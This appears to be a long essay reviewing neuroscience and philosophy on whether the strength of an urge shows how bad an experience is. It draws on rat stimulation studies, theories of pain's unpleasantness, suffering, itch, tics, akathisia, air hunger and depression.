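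### Rats that sought out an electrified rod

An urge can even be directed at something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala of rats sensitive to light, and implanted an optical fibre so that a laser could activate them. (The amygdala plays a large part in both fear and reward.) They placed each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamps when touched. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod. The main comparison was between 16 of these rats and 6 control rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser.

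The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away from it, and many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock but soon came back, and most of them chewed or nibbled the rod. When the researchers hid the rod behind a barrier, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over, about five times each per session. Rats also worked to hear a sound associated with the rod. When the laser was off, the stimulated rats touched the rod much less and began to bury it.

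The rats' flinching is evidence that the stimulation did not dull the pain. So is the result of another test, in which the same stimulation made rats freeze more at a sound that predicted an unavoidable shock. Warlow and colleagues also distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt". The rats sniffed closely at the rod and sometimes held back a paw, which suggests that they were attracted to the rod rather than to the shocks.

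Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with larger groups. They stimulated amygdala neurons in general in 26 rats, and only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor in 19 others. Rats in both groups received about 14 shocks a session, while controls received fewer than 2. When the laser was off, contacts fell to roughly a fifth of their earlier level or less, and they rose again when it came back on.

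The rats may instead have been seeking the stimulation and putting up with the shocks. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* (2024) found that rats would lick an empty bottle to get stimulation of the central amygdala, and about 60% of the rats in each of Nguyen and Berridge's two groups also worked for it. However, the rats that wouldn't work for it still sought out the rod, and they were not significantly less attracted to it than the rats that would. Nguyen and Berridge also point out that none of the rats stayed near the rod without touching it, which would have given them the stimulation without any shocks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rats spent 33 to 44% of the session within two centimetres of the rod and so got plenty of stimulation between shocks.

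Stimulated rats were no more attracted than controls to a dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shock helped to make the live rod attractive. But the stimulated rats touched the dummy 18 to 20 times, more often than they touched the live rod. These counts are hard to compare directly, partly because sessions with the live rod ended after 20 shocks. There probably was some positive attraction to the live rod, because the stimulated rats climbed barriers to reach it and sought out smells and sounds associated with it. The higher count for the dummy could mean that the stimulation mostly stopped the shocks from putting the rats off, but that would not explain this behaviour.

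If so, a strong pull towards something is poor evidence that having it will be pleasant. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether an urge to escape a pain can vary independently of the pain's unpleasantness, because the laser changed a pull towards an object.

### Lowering dopamine in people

People can report how much they want something and how much they enjoy it. In *High dose pimozide does not block amphetamine-induced euphoria in normal volunteers*, Brauer and de Wit (1997) gave healthy volunteers pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before giving them amphetamine. The volunteers still became euphoric. In *Mood-elevating effects of d-amphetamine and incentive salience*, Leyton and colleagues (2007) lowered people's dopamine by giving them a mixture that lacked the amino acids the body uses to make it. Amphetamine still lifted their mood. Berridge and Kringelbach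 (2015) reviewed these studies and concluded that lowering dopamine function leaves people's ratings of drug pleasure intact even when it reduces their ratings of wanting.

A treatment's failure to reduce pleasure is weak evidence by itself, because the treatment may have been too mild. This is less likely if the treatment reduced wanting, although wanting could just be more sensitive to small changes in dopamine. Dopamine levels in people also correlate better with ratings of wanting a reward than with ratings of its pleasure, according to Anselme and Robinson. Some Parkinson's patients who take dopamine-boosting medicine come to want it more and more without liking it more. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review of research on the loss of pleasure, concludes that changing dopamine doesn't reliably change 'liking' in animals or humans.

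### Disputes about the theory

Many neuroscientists think dopamine mainly serves learning. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected food but stop responding once a cue reliably predicts it, as if they were signalling an error in the animal's expectations. Later researchers stimulated dopamine neurons when a reward arrived, and rats then responded to a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Anselme and Robinson reply that the rats may already have learned about the cue and only lacked the motivation to respond. They also mention evidence that dopamine may signal incentive salience in one part of the nucleus accumbens and prediction error in another, so both sides could be partly right.

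Salt appetite, one of the theory's best examples, may not depend on dopamine in the expected place, the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors there in rats had no effect on salt appetite, though it did affect how much water they drank. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* (2019) argues that no model with a single dopamine mechanism for all drug reward can explain why rats and people value heroin and cocaine so differently in different surroundings.

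In one rival to the kappa model, the rat has a good enough internal map of its world to work out that salt would now be valuable, and it approaches the lever for that reason. Zhang and colleagues grant that such a model could explain the sudden change, but they think it odd that the value would disappear whenever the cue does. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) presents another rival, which adds a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state to an otherwise standard learning model. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) describes a related approach, in which salt is good or bad depending on the body's sodium level.

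Even if one of these rivals is correct, the strength of an urge still depends on both the body's present state and past experience. Several views about dopamine are also compatible with 'wanting' being separate from pleasure. But Berridge co-authored the salt and rod studies and the kappa model, so more replications from other laboratories would help.

### What a rat's behaviour leaves out

Felt urgency is an experience, and none of the animal experiments measures experience. Berridge puts 'wanting' and 'liking' in quotation marks partly to distinguish these underlying processes from conscious feelings. A rat that climbs a barrier to reach a rod is strongly motivated, but its behavior doesn't show whether it feels an urge, or whether that urge would be pleasant or unpleasant. Facial 'liking' reactions normally accompany pleasure in humans, but they don't show that the rat feels pleasure either.

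In people, strong motivation sometimes occurs without a corresponding feeling. Anselme and Robinson describe a study by Fischman and Foltin in which recovering addicts chose between injections of cocaine and salt water. At the lowest dose, 4 milligrams, they chose cocaine more often, yet they reported no more effect from it than from salt water and thought they had sampled the two equally. In other experiments, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues flashed smiling faces at people too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a sweet drink, but their reported feelings didn't change.

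In both cases the motivation was fairly weak. Stronger 'wanting' may usually become conscious, as it does in drug craving, but nobody knows how strong it must be for a rat to feel it, or whether rats feel it at all. It is also unclear how separate conscious wanting is from 'wanting' in humans. Anselme and Robinson think that 'wanting' can occur without conscious wanting, but they say there is no evidence yet of conscious wanting without underlying 'wanting'. Someone who infers from an animal's frantic efforts that it is in a bad state is therefore assuming that the animal feels an urge and that the urge is unpleasant.

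## Pain: why the urge and the badness usually go together

A woman who steps into a bath that is too hot feels a pain that is bad for her, and the pain makes her lift her foot out. Almost everyone accepts both facts, but philosophers disagree about how they are connected. If the urge to get out is part of what makes the pain bad, removing the urge would make the pain less bad. If the pain is bad because of how it feels, and the feeling merely causes the urge, a drug or a distraction could weaken the urge and leave the pain just as bad.

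The dispute is mainly about unpleasantness, which may be only one part of pain. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, describe the common view that a jab with a pin activates two pathways in the brain, one producing the unpleasantness and the other producing the rest of the sensation. Philosophers who accept this division ask what makes the sensation unpleasant, and their main answers are a felt quality, a command, a perception and a desire.

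### Four accounts of unpleasantness

The simplest answer is that unpleasantness is a quality we feel, much as pitch is a quality we hear. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, rejects such theories because, like Sidgwick, he can find no single feeling that all pleasures share, and he thinks the same problem arises for pains. He adds that if pleasure and pain were just two feelings, it would be a mystery why they are opposites. Middle C on a piano sounds different from F sharp on a banjo, but neither is the opposite of the other. Bain and Brady mention that other philosophers find it obvious from introspection that unpleasantness is a felt quality, so introspection doesn't settle the question here, just as it didn't for Locke and Sidgwick. If the felt-quality view is right, the badness lies in the feeling, and the feeling causes the urge. It may do so very reliably,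 since animals that felt pain and did nothing about it would tend to die young, but nothing in the feeling itself guarantees the urge.

Colin Klein, Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez defend imperativism, the view that an unpleasant pain is a kind of command. On this view, the pain directs a person to do something, whereas seeing a red cube only informs her that it is there. According to Bain's *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), Klein's command is to stop what one is doing, and Martínez's is to get rid of a disturbance in the body.

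Martínez also has an explanation of why pain is bad, which Bain (2017) discusses in *Why Take Painkillers?* Martínez thinks a pain inserts a new goal into the person's ranking and pushes other goals down, and that this intrusion makes the pain bad. On his view, the push is part of the unpleasantness, and the badness is an effect of the push.

Bain argues against the view that pain is bad because it intrudes. In his example, Stan is walking barefoot along a beach at sunset, calmly awaiting a painless death that he knows is minutes away. He wants to see the sun disappear. In one version, he treads on a sharp stone and feels a brief, intense pain, which does no damage and doesn't upset him but makes him miss the moment. In another, a rustle in the bushes distracts him and he misses it too. The interruption is equal, yet the version with the pain seems slightly worse for him. This is convincing,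 because denying it means saying that the pain itself made no difference to how things went for Stan. Bain also points out that an urge not to step on the cracks in the pavement can intrude without being unpleasant, and that pleasures intrude as well. If intrusion were what made pain bad, the pleasure of an absorbing novel would be bad in the same way as a burn.

In *More of me! Less of me!* (2019), Barlassina and Hayward take the command to be about the experience itself. On their view, an unpleasant experience commands "Less of me!" and a pleasant one commands "More of me!" Their *Loopy Regulations* (2019) gives the example of morning coffee, whose pleasant taste moves people to drink more and so get more of the taste. Other imperativists object that pain is about dealing with threats to the body, not with itself. If Barlassina and Hayward are right, a push against the experience is part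 of its unpleasantness, so no experience could be unpleasant without one. But the push need not always feel urgent, since a command can be weak.

Bain's own view, evaluativism, treats pain as a perception. The woman's pain represents her foot as damaged, and it is unpleasant because it also represents the damage as bad for her. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye hold a similar view. Bain thinks that perceiving the damage as bad moves her to do something about her foot without any further desire, so on his view the urge to lift it is an effect of the unpleasantness.

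Evaluativists disagree about why unpleasant pain is bad. Cutter and Tye say it is bad because the person wants not to be in it, and they think this desire forms "naturally and spontaneously" in a mind that is working properly. Bain objects with an imaginary man, Coolman, who has thought about his intensely unpleasant pain but has no desire for the unpleasantness to stop. Cutter and Tye's view seems to imply that the pain isn't bad for him in itself, which Bain finds hard to believe. Babies are a more realistic case, because they may be unable to form desires about their own experiences, yet their pain is surely bad for them. If Bain is right, the badness doesn't depend on an urge or a desire.

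Heathwood thinks that a sensation is unpleasant exactly when the person having it wants, for its own sake, that very sensation not to be occurring. The desire has to be for its own sake because people can want a sensation for other reasons without finding it pleasant. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol, for example, may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working. By "desire" Heathwood means only favouring something, a mental thumbs up, and a person can disfavour a sensation without feeling driven to do anything. So on his view the wanting is part of what makes up unpleasantness, and felt urgency only accompanies it.

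One objection to Heathwood's theory is that people want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant, not the other way round. Heathwood replies that there is some truth in both explanations. People order a beer because they expect the taste to be pleasant, which on his theory means they expect to want the taste while they are drinking. Once they are drinking, the wanting makes the taste pleasant. He admits that this is the less intuitive answer, but accepts it because his theory explains what different pleasures have in common and why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites.

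Bain raises another problem for desire theories with Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he believes is off. The disposition explains why he reaches for the switch, but it gives him no reason to. If wanting a pain to stop were only a disposition like this, it wouldn't explain why it makes sense to lift one's foot out of the bath. Heathwood's favouring is presumably more than a disposition, although he takes it as basic. The example works better against the idea that a strong urge to change a state shows that the state is bad, because the man could feel a very strong urge to turn on the radios and we still wouldn't know whether a silent radio was bad for him.

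### The painkiller objection

If the woman cannot get her foot out of the water, she has an obvious reason to take a painkiller, but Bain argues that imperativists can't explain that reason. The painkiller only stops the command to take her foot out without helping her obey it, and it is hard to see why receiving a command is so bad. An imperativist might compare pain to an order shouted so loudly that it hurts the ears, but then the order is bad because it hurts, which is what the imperativist needed to explain. An imperativist might also reply that we should obey pain because it generally protects the body. Bain imagines someone whose brain an evil genius has rewired so that injuries never hurt but a lover's gentle touch is agony. Her pain no longer protects her, yet she still has an excellent reason to make it stop.

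Barlassina and Hayward's version does better, because taking a painkiller obeys the command "Less of me!" This would explain why pain moves people to take painkillers. It doesn't yet explain why they are better off for taking them, since the man with the radios also acts on his disposition and is no better off for it.

Michael Brady and Hilla Jacobson, among others, have raised a similar objection to Bain's view. If an unpleasant pain is a warning that the woman's foot is in a bad state, taking a painkiller looks like shooting the messenger. Correctly believing that you are seriously ill doesn't make your situation worse, apart from the belief's effects. They ask why perceiving that her foot is in a bad state should make the woman's situation worse.

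Bain first replied by comparing pain with grief and fear. In grief, a death strikes someone as terrible for her, and we pity her for being in that state as well as for the death. A man who fears a spider he knows is harmless is also in a bad state. So it can be bad for people that things seem bad to them. In the 2017 paper, Bain adds that someone in pain seems to encounter the bad condition of her body, while someone who only believes her body is in that condition, or hears about it from a doctor, doesn't. He thinks this may also explain why imagining a pain needn't hurt. It isn't obvious why an encounter should feel so different from a belief, but Bain says this is a general puzzle about perception, since seeing a red cube also feels different from judging that there is one.

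This is a reasonable defence, but Bain concedes that he hasn't explained what is bad about perceiving one's body as being in a bad state, and says that his opponents haven't explained their own basic claims either. So his account of unpleasantness is compatible with pain being bad, but someone who didn't already know that pain was bad would have trouble inferring that from it.

More importantly for urgency, Bain also claims that the unpleasantness of pain by itself drives people to protect the body, not to take painkillers. They take painkillers because of a separate desire to be rid of the unpleasantness. He compares this with guilt, which moves people to make amends. A guilty man who forgets what he did stops feeling guilty, but he hasn't made amends.

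If this is right, the woman in the bath has two urges, one to get her foot out of the water and one to stop hurting, and lifting her foot satisfies both. In other cases, the two urges lead to different actions, or only one is present. A man with a sprained ankle may take a pill to stop the pain and still limp to protect the ankle, while a man with a headache has nothing to protect and just wants the pain to stop. How frantically a person guards a limb may therefore show how dangerous the injury seems to them, which needn't match how much it hurts.

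### Pain that keeps its push and pain that loses it

Fulkerson and Cohen, in *The Agony of Reason*, compare two decisions. A woman who decides to go to the beach instead of finishing a paper may still think the deadline matters, but that thought no longer has much influence on what she does. If she decides to have an injection that requires her to stay completely still for two minutes, she has to keep holding herself still while the needle is in, even though she has already weighed the pain against the benefit. She feels the urge to escape the pain without first judging that escaping would be best, so the urge can be a sign that the injection hurts even when she is glad to be having it.

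Fulkerson and Cohen also describe attempts to give a substitute for pain to people who cannot suffer physically, such as those with severe leprosy. These people tended to ignore warning bells and flashing lights until the signals were intense enough to cause suffering. Information about damage wasn't enough to move them, which suggests that the urge comes from the unpleasantness. But a louder bell is also harder to ignore for other reasons, so unpleasantness may not be the only explanation. Once the alarms did hurt, people acted to switch them off rather than to avoid the injury, which is roughly how a painkiller deals with pain.

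If the urge comes from the unpleasantness, people whose pain stops being unpleasant should lose the urge. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, seem to have lost both the unpleasantness and the urge. Bain and Brady report that these patients say they feel pain when someone pinches or pricks them, but don't mind it. They don't grimace or pull away, and sometimes they smile. One may turn his hand over so that the examiner can prick the other side.

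The evidence comes from very few people. The 1988 report by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues, which Bain and Brady cite, covered six patients. Philosophers also dispute what such patients' words show. Anyone who thinks pain is unpleasant by definition can deny that these patients are in pain, though Bain and Brady suspect that doing so is more a decision about how to use the word "pain" than a discovery. Bain suggests that the patients may lack the usual concern for their bodies, and so don't perceive an injury as bad for them. A desire theorist can say that they have the sensation without wanting it to stop, and tranquilists also cite the condition as support for their view. All these descriptions fit because the unpleasantness and the urge disappear together, so asymbolia can't show which depends on the other.

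Some patients who take morphine for chronic pain similarly say that they still have the pain but it no longer bothers them. In 2012, Bain mentioned evidence that morphine patients do want their pain to stop, and are unbothered only in the sense that it no longer makes them anxious. Yet in 2017 he used morphine as his example of a drug that sometimes removes all the unpleasantness and leaves the pain. Perhaps both happen, in which case "it doesn't bother me" could mean either that the pain is no longer unpleasant or that the patient no longer worries about it.

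Surgeons also used to treat some chronic pain with lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain. Bain quotes Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall, who wrote that these patients said they still had the "little" pain, but the "big" pain, the suffering and anguish, had gone. Yet the patients complained loudly about pinpricks and mild burns. Bain thinks the operation arguably left the unpleasantness alone and removed the anxiety that used to follow it. If so, the patients had an unpleasant pain that troubled them much less, which is some evidence that the urge and the badness can separate. But Bain relies on a summary of patients' reports that doesn't include how many patients made them. The complaints about pinpricks also suggest that the patients still had the urge to avoid them.

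Researchers have changed how strongly a reward attracts animals and people without changing how much they enjoy it. The philosopher Adam Shriver has argued that pain may be different, and doubts that its unpleasantness can be separated from the motivation to escape it. The evidence from patients mostly fits his view. In asymbolia both disappear, and after lobotomy both seem to survive for a pinprick. The behavior of the rats that kept returning to an electrified rod is also consistent with it, because the laser acted on their attraction to the rod.

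However, the fact that researchers haven't found unpleasantness and motivation separated in animals is weak evidence if they judge how unpleasant a pain is by how hard the animal works to escape it, which would be another case of incorporation bias. People can rate a pain's unpleasantness and their urge to escape it separately, so a treatment that reliably lowered only one rating would count against Shriver. Sidgwick's dull toothache already fits Shriver's view poorly, unless a latent urge counts as motivation.

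### From pain to suffering

Severe pain usually makes people suffer, but a pain can be unpleasant without causing suffering. Kauppinen (2019), in *The World According to Suffering*, gives the example of stepping on a Lego brick. He contrasts this with the suffering caused by his infected wisdom tooth, which began as sore gums. When painkillers stopped working, he couldn't sit, stand or lie down, his children's ordinary requests irritated him, and he could think of nothing but the tooth. Philosophers disagree about what suffering adds to an unpleasant pain.

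In a 2018 book that Kauppinen quotes, Brady holds that we suffer when we have an unpleasant feeling and mind having it, which means having an occurrent desire for the feeling not to be occurring. He defines an occurrent desire by its effects on attention, motivation and deliberation, so it needn't have any particular feel. On his account, boredom can be suffering although it isn't intense, and someone can be tired or hungry without suffering.

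Kauppinen thinks this is roughly right for toothache but wrong for grief. A mother who has lost a child in an accident wants the child back, but she may not want her grief to end, because it seems to her the right response to what has happened. Brady could say that she wants the grief to stop and also has a higher-order desire for it to continue. Kauppinen replies that this doesn't match what grief is like, and that the only reason to believe she wants the grief to stop is that Brady's theory requires it.

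On Kauppinen's account, a person suffers when her whole situation appears to call for change, she feels an aversion to it, and she sees no way to change it for now. This has to pervade her experience, either because everything looks bleak or because she can think of little else. A pain causes suffering when it changes how everything looks in this way. He quotes Havi Carel, who has a chronic lung disease, on how a bicycle went from being an invitation to spend an afternoon outdoors to a relic of her past. The woman who touches the hot pan feels about as much urgency as anyone can, but by this standard she doesn't suffer if she snatches her hand away and thinks no more about it.

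Grief also complicates the idea that an urge to escape one's present state is a better sign of badness than urgency in general. The grieving mother is in a very bad state, but she wants the world to change, and a pill that ended her grief would not give her what she wants. In this respect her longing is more like the novel reader's pull towards the last chapter than like the urge to escape a burn. An observer could tell her longing from the reader's only by knowing something else, such as that her wish is hopeless or that her longing hurts.

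On Brady's account, suffering requires a desire that affects attention and motivation, although the person need not feel it as a push. Kauppinen requires a felt aversion. Kauppinen's definition therefore guarantees sensitivity, meaning that suffering always comes with some felt urge for things to be different, and Brady's nearly does. Neither definition guarantees specificity, meaning that every urge is a sign of suffering, because Brady also requires the experience to be unpleasant and Kauppinen requires the aversion to be pervasive. Nor does either guarantee tracking, which would require a stronger urge to mean worse suffering.

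This guarantee matters little if it depends on how we define suffering. Kauppinen considers the objection, citing Ian Tully's work on depression, that someone who has lost all desire may suffer without feeling any aversion to her situation. He replies that a depressed person who is suffering must be thinking something like "Please God, not this!", and that without such a wish she would have accepted her condition and would no longer be suffering. He may be right about many depressed people, but his reply can't count as evidence that bad states always come with urgency, because he would reclassify any exception as not suffering. He does allow that a complete lack of anything positive might be suffering "of a sort". Whatever we call her state, it could still be bad for her. Similarly, Stan doesn't suffer by Kauppinen's definition when he treads on the stone, but the pain still seems slightly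 bad for him.

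## Mild discomfort, itch and low mood

A burn is very unpleasant and comes with a strong urge to relieve it. In milder states, the unpleasantness and the urge often differ in strength. A mosquito bite hardly hurts, but it can be very hard to leave alone. Someone in a low mood may feel wretched all afternoon and have no urge to get up. If we judged the two states by the strength of the urge, we would conclude that the bite was worse.

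### Itch, tics and restless legs

Sidgwick relied on his own introspection about a tickle, but researchers have since asked many people to rate similar sensations. These researchers disagree about whether an itch is unpleasant by definition. *Topical Capsaicin in Poly(lactic-co-glycolic)acid (PLGA) Nanoparticles Decreases Acute Itch and Heat Pain* defines itch as a sensation that evokes a desire to scratch. *Peripheral signaling pathways contributing to non-histaminergic itch in humans* defines it as an unpleasant sensation that evokes that desire. On either definition, someone who rates how much they itch is partly rating the urge to scratch, so we wouldn't learn much from a close match between ratings of itch and ratings of the urge.

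Separate ratings of itch and the urge to scratch are more useful. *Reduced Descending Itch Inhibition in Peripheral Neuropathy Patients With Chronic Pruritus* used an electric current to produce itch and recorded itch, urge to scratch and pain separately. Of the control participants, 73.3% felt a need to scratch, although the current caused little pain. The rest apparently itched without wanting to scratch. In the small brain-imaging study *Sex Differences in Itch Perception and Modulation by Distraction*, women rated the itch at 4.3 on average and men at 3.1, but their desire to scratch didn't differ significantly.

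However, a sensation can be unpleasant without being painful. The 53 participants in *Do Tonic Itch and Pain Stimuli Draw Attention towards Their Location?* rated unpleasantness separately from itch and pain, and found the itch periods more unpleasant than the control periods. These results separate the urge to scratch from itch and from pain, but they don't show how closely the urge follows the unpleasantness. In *Role of Conditioning and Verbal Suggestion in Placebo and Nocebo Effects*, researchers slowly increased a current and asked people to report the first itch, the first urge to scratch and the first moment when they couldn't resist scratching. If people also rated unpleasantness at each of these points, we could see how much unpleasantness accompanies an irresistible urge.

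Scratching also feels good, which makes it harder to judge how bad the itch was. In *Brain's Reward Circuits Mediate Itch Relief*, people rated the pleasure of scratching themselves at 5.6 when they had an itch and 3.5 when they didn't. The Indian Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna wrote that there is pleasure in scratching a sore, but more in having no sore, a view the essay *Scratching the sore* defends. One reader objected that scratching an itch can be much more pleasant than not having one. The author asked in reply whether anyone would choose a mild chronic itch for the sake of scratching it. Probably few people would, which suggests that the discomfort of such an itch outweighs the pleasure. But the reader seems to be right about a brief itch that one can scratch at once.

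People with Tourette's syndrome and other tic disorders often feel an urge before a tic, such as a blink or a shrug, and many compare it to an itch. In *Premonitory Urge and Tic Severity, Comorbidities, and Quality of Life* (Brandt, Essing and colleagues, 2023), 291 adults with tics rated the strength of the urge before each of their tics from 1 to 11, and separately reported what it felt like. *Premonitory urge in tic disorders* (Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues, 2025) states that 61% of these adults reported tension and 43% discomfort. The strength of the urge did not differ with what it felt like, so urges that felt like discomfort were on average no stronger than those that felt like energy needing release.

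This is some evidence that a strong urge to tic need not be very unpleasant. But people only said whether an urge felt like discomfort, not how uncomfortable it was, and tension can be unpleasant too. *From urge to action* presents the opposing view, that the urge is aversive and that people learn to tic because the tic relieves it. Consistent with this, Brandt and colleagues found that people who ever felt relief felt it after 85% of their tics. But relief from tension doesn't show that the tension was very bad, since people also feel relief when they sneeze.

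Wohlgemuth and colleagues reviewed 155 studies and found only two, both small, that supported the claim that the urges are distressing. In one, 57% of 28 participants said that their urges bothered them more than their tics. In the other, some of 42 young people called their urges uncomfortable or painful. One of the scales in the review grades an urge by how long the person can ignore it, from "a considerable amount of time" to needing relief almost immediately. This is a good measure of urgency, but using it to measure distress would assume that more urgent urges are more distressing, which is the point in question.

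Restless legs syndrome is an urge to move the legs that gets worse at rest and in the evening. Walking or stretching relieves it. The diagnostic criteria in *A gradual and sustainable approach to diagnosing sleep and circadian disturbances* require the urge, which is "usually, but not always" accompanied by unpleasant sensations. *Algorithms for the diagnosis and treatment of restless legs syndrome* also allows that a patient may have the urge without any uncomfortable sensation. Such patients would be good evidence that the urge can occur without discomfort in the legs, though the urge itself might still be unpleasant. They may also be unusual, since *Nerve Decompression and Restless Legs Syndrome* cites a finding that pain is the main symptom for more than half of patients.

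*Severity of restless leg syndrome in patients undergoing hemodialysis* explains that the usual severity scale has separate questions about discomfort and the need to move. These two scores are added to the scores from eight other questions to give a total out of 40. A patient who scores 4 for discomfort and 1 for the need to move therefore gets the same total as one who scores 1 and 4, if their other answers match. Anyone studying how urgency relates to unpleasantness would need the separate answers.

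### Akathisia and air hunger

The urge to move can be terrible. Akathisia is an inner restlessness that makes people pace or rock from foot to foot, or leaves them unable to sit still. It is mostly a side effect of antipsychotic drugs, and *Drug Efficacy in the Treatment of Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia* estimates that it affects 14 to 35% of patients who take them. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* describes the feeling as "unbearable" and reports that suicidal behaviour is more common among patients who have it.

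People with schizophrenia may be distressed for many other reasons, but akathisia also occurs in people without a psychotic illness. *Antidepressants and Violence* quotes doctors who gave patients reserpine for high blood pressure in the 1950s. Some patients became tense and restless and felt "very uncomfortable", and one was in such a panic by the second night that the doctors stopped the drug. The drug probably caused the distress, but these reports don't show that the urge to move was the distressing part, because the patients were anxious as well as restless.

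An observer also can't tell from pacing alone whether a patient feels restless. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* says that the feeling often seems to drive the movement, but it also describes "pseudo-akathisia", in which a patient looks restless without feeling so. A nurse who saw a patient rocking from foot to foot would have to ask whether the patient was suffering.

Breathlessness offers better evidence, because researchers can produce it safely in healthy people. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* distinguishes air hunger, the feeling of not getting enough air, from the effort of breathing and from tightness in the chest. In *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea*, Banzett and colleagues (2008) compared air hunger with effort in 12 volunteers. To produce effort, they had the volunteers breathe as hard as they could against a resistance, which took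 15 times the work of breathing at rest. To produce air hunger, they raised the carbon dioxide in the volunteers' lungs while limiting how much air they breathed, until the breathlessness was about as intense as in the first condition. In a third condition, they increased the air hunger until the volunteers couldn't tolerate it.

The volunteers rated the intensity and unpleasantness of each sensation. The average ratio of unpleasantness to intensity was 0.64 for hard breathing, 0.95 for moderate air hunger and 1.09 for the strongest air hunger. All 12 volunteers said they would rather repeat the hard breathing than either kind of air hunger.

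The study was small, and the volunteers rated the intensity of the sensation, not the urge to breathe. But it shows that two kinds of breathlessness can be about equally intense and still differ a good deal in unpleasantness. If the same is true of urges, we can't tell how bad an urge is from its strength without knowing what kind it is.

An urge may become agonising partly because it can't be satisfied. A person can scratch an itch or get up and walk, but the volunteers with air hunger could not take the breath they wanted, and pacing tends to bring little relief from akathisia. This fits Sidgwick's view that desire becomes painful when something blocks it. In a study that Wohlgemuth and colleagues describe, 88% of participants said their urge grew stronger if they were prevented from making their movements. A mosquito bite inside a plaster cast might likewise be far worse than one on a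 bare arm. But obstruction can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers who breathed against a resistance were also failing. They stopped when they could no longer reach the target, and none of them signalled severe discomfort. Lack of air threatens life in a way that hard work doesn't, so we may have evolved to find it especially unpleasant.

### Discomfort that nobody notices

When a refrigerator stops after humming all evening, people in the kitchen can realise that the noise had been bothering them. Tight waistbands and slight headaches can have a similar effect. People would have said they were fine and felt no urge to do anything, yet they feel noticeably better when the discomfort stops.

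A person who feels relief after a change may not have been in discomfort all along. Relief can be pleasant because of the contrast with what came before, and a person who now feels unusually comfortable may wrongly infer that they were uncomfortable earlier. They may also have felt the discomfort only for the last few seconds, when the change drew their attention to it.

Asking them earlier doesn't fully solve the problem, because the question directs their attention to the sensation. In *Do Tonic Itch and Pain Stimuli Draw Attention towards Their Location?*, 10 of the 53 participants reported some itch before the experiment began, and 5 of them attributed it to being asked about itch. The question may have made them notice an itch they already had, or it may have created one. A similar doubt applies to Sidgwick's toothache, since someone who says they would like to be rid of it is attending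 to it as they answer.

Indirect evidence may be better. If a man with an unnoticed headache is short with his children, but more patient on evenings when he has unknowingly taken aspirin, the headache was probably affecting him. This wouldn't prove that it felt bad, because a bodily disturbance can affect someone's behaviour without their feeling it. But if his mood was also worse on the evenings without aspirin, it would be reasonable to think the headache made his experience slightly worse, even though he never thought about his head.

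### Low mood without drive

Low mood is a more serious case of unpleasantness without urgency, because a severely depressed person has clearly noticed feeling bad. We need to separate this misery from apathy, a lack of motivation, and anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, which often accompany it. The *DSM-5*, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, allows a diagnosis of major depression based on either low mood or anhedonia, together with other symptoms, so two people with the same diagnosis may feel quite different.

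*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* argues that anhedonia can involve a failure to want rewards, to enjoy them or to learn about them. For example, a woman who has stopped seeing her friends might get no pleasure from their company, or she might enjoy it as much as ever once she is there but never feel like going. Someone who knew only that she stayed at home couldn't tell which was true.

Apathy doesn't imply misery either. Some people with Parkinson's disease become apathetic without reporting low mood, and the rats that lost most of their dopamine kept their 'liking' for sweet food. Research on apathy shows that the brain's systems for motivation can fail while other feelings remain, but it doesn't prove by itself that people can be miserable without an urge to change anything. If pleasure can remain when motivation is lost, unpleasantness plausibly can too, and many depressed people do describe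 feeling dreadful and being unable to do anything about it.

In Shaver's example, a depressed person wants the feeling to go away but does nothing about it. She may think that nothing will help, or everything may take too much effort. But her want, like a readiness to be rid of a toothache, need not be a felt urge. A tranquilist has to say either that she has a conscious craving that doesn't show in her actions, or that her state isn't bad in itself. The first claim needs evidence from what she says about her experience, and the second is very hard to believe.

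Someone who looks for misery by looking for desperate behaviour will tend to find agitated people and miss apathetic ones. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* reports that suicide is correlated with agitation and restlessness. This doesn't show that agitated misery is worse than apathetic misery, because a person with little drive is less likely to act on any wish, including a wish to die.

### Whether wanting is part of suffering or a result of it

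Michael St. Jules, who writes on animal welfare, and Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motivation, have disagreed about how to describe such cases. St. Jules thinks that suffering is at least unpleasantness plus desire, where desire is mainly the pull of motivational salience on attention. If suffering had little or no effect on attention, he thinks we would call it mild at most, and perhaps not suffering at all.

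Byrnes says instead that suffering is roughly displeasure plus involuntary attention to it, and that wanting comes afterwards, as a result of the two. His evidence is that when we think about an easily ignored discomfort, we immediately want it to stop. St. Jules could answer that the wanting began when the discomfort started to pull on attention, because he thinks this sort of wanting consists mostly of that pull.

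If so, they may be giving two names to one thing. Byrnes objects that a watch that beeps every ten minutes in a quiet room draws attention involuntarily, even though people who hear it need not want anything. St. Jules replies that the beep, like a car alarm, draws attention because it is sudden, not through motivational salience. This is a fair reply, but it means we can't identify desire from the fact that something has captured attention unless we also know why it did.

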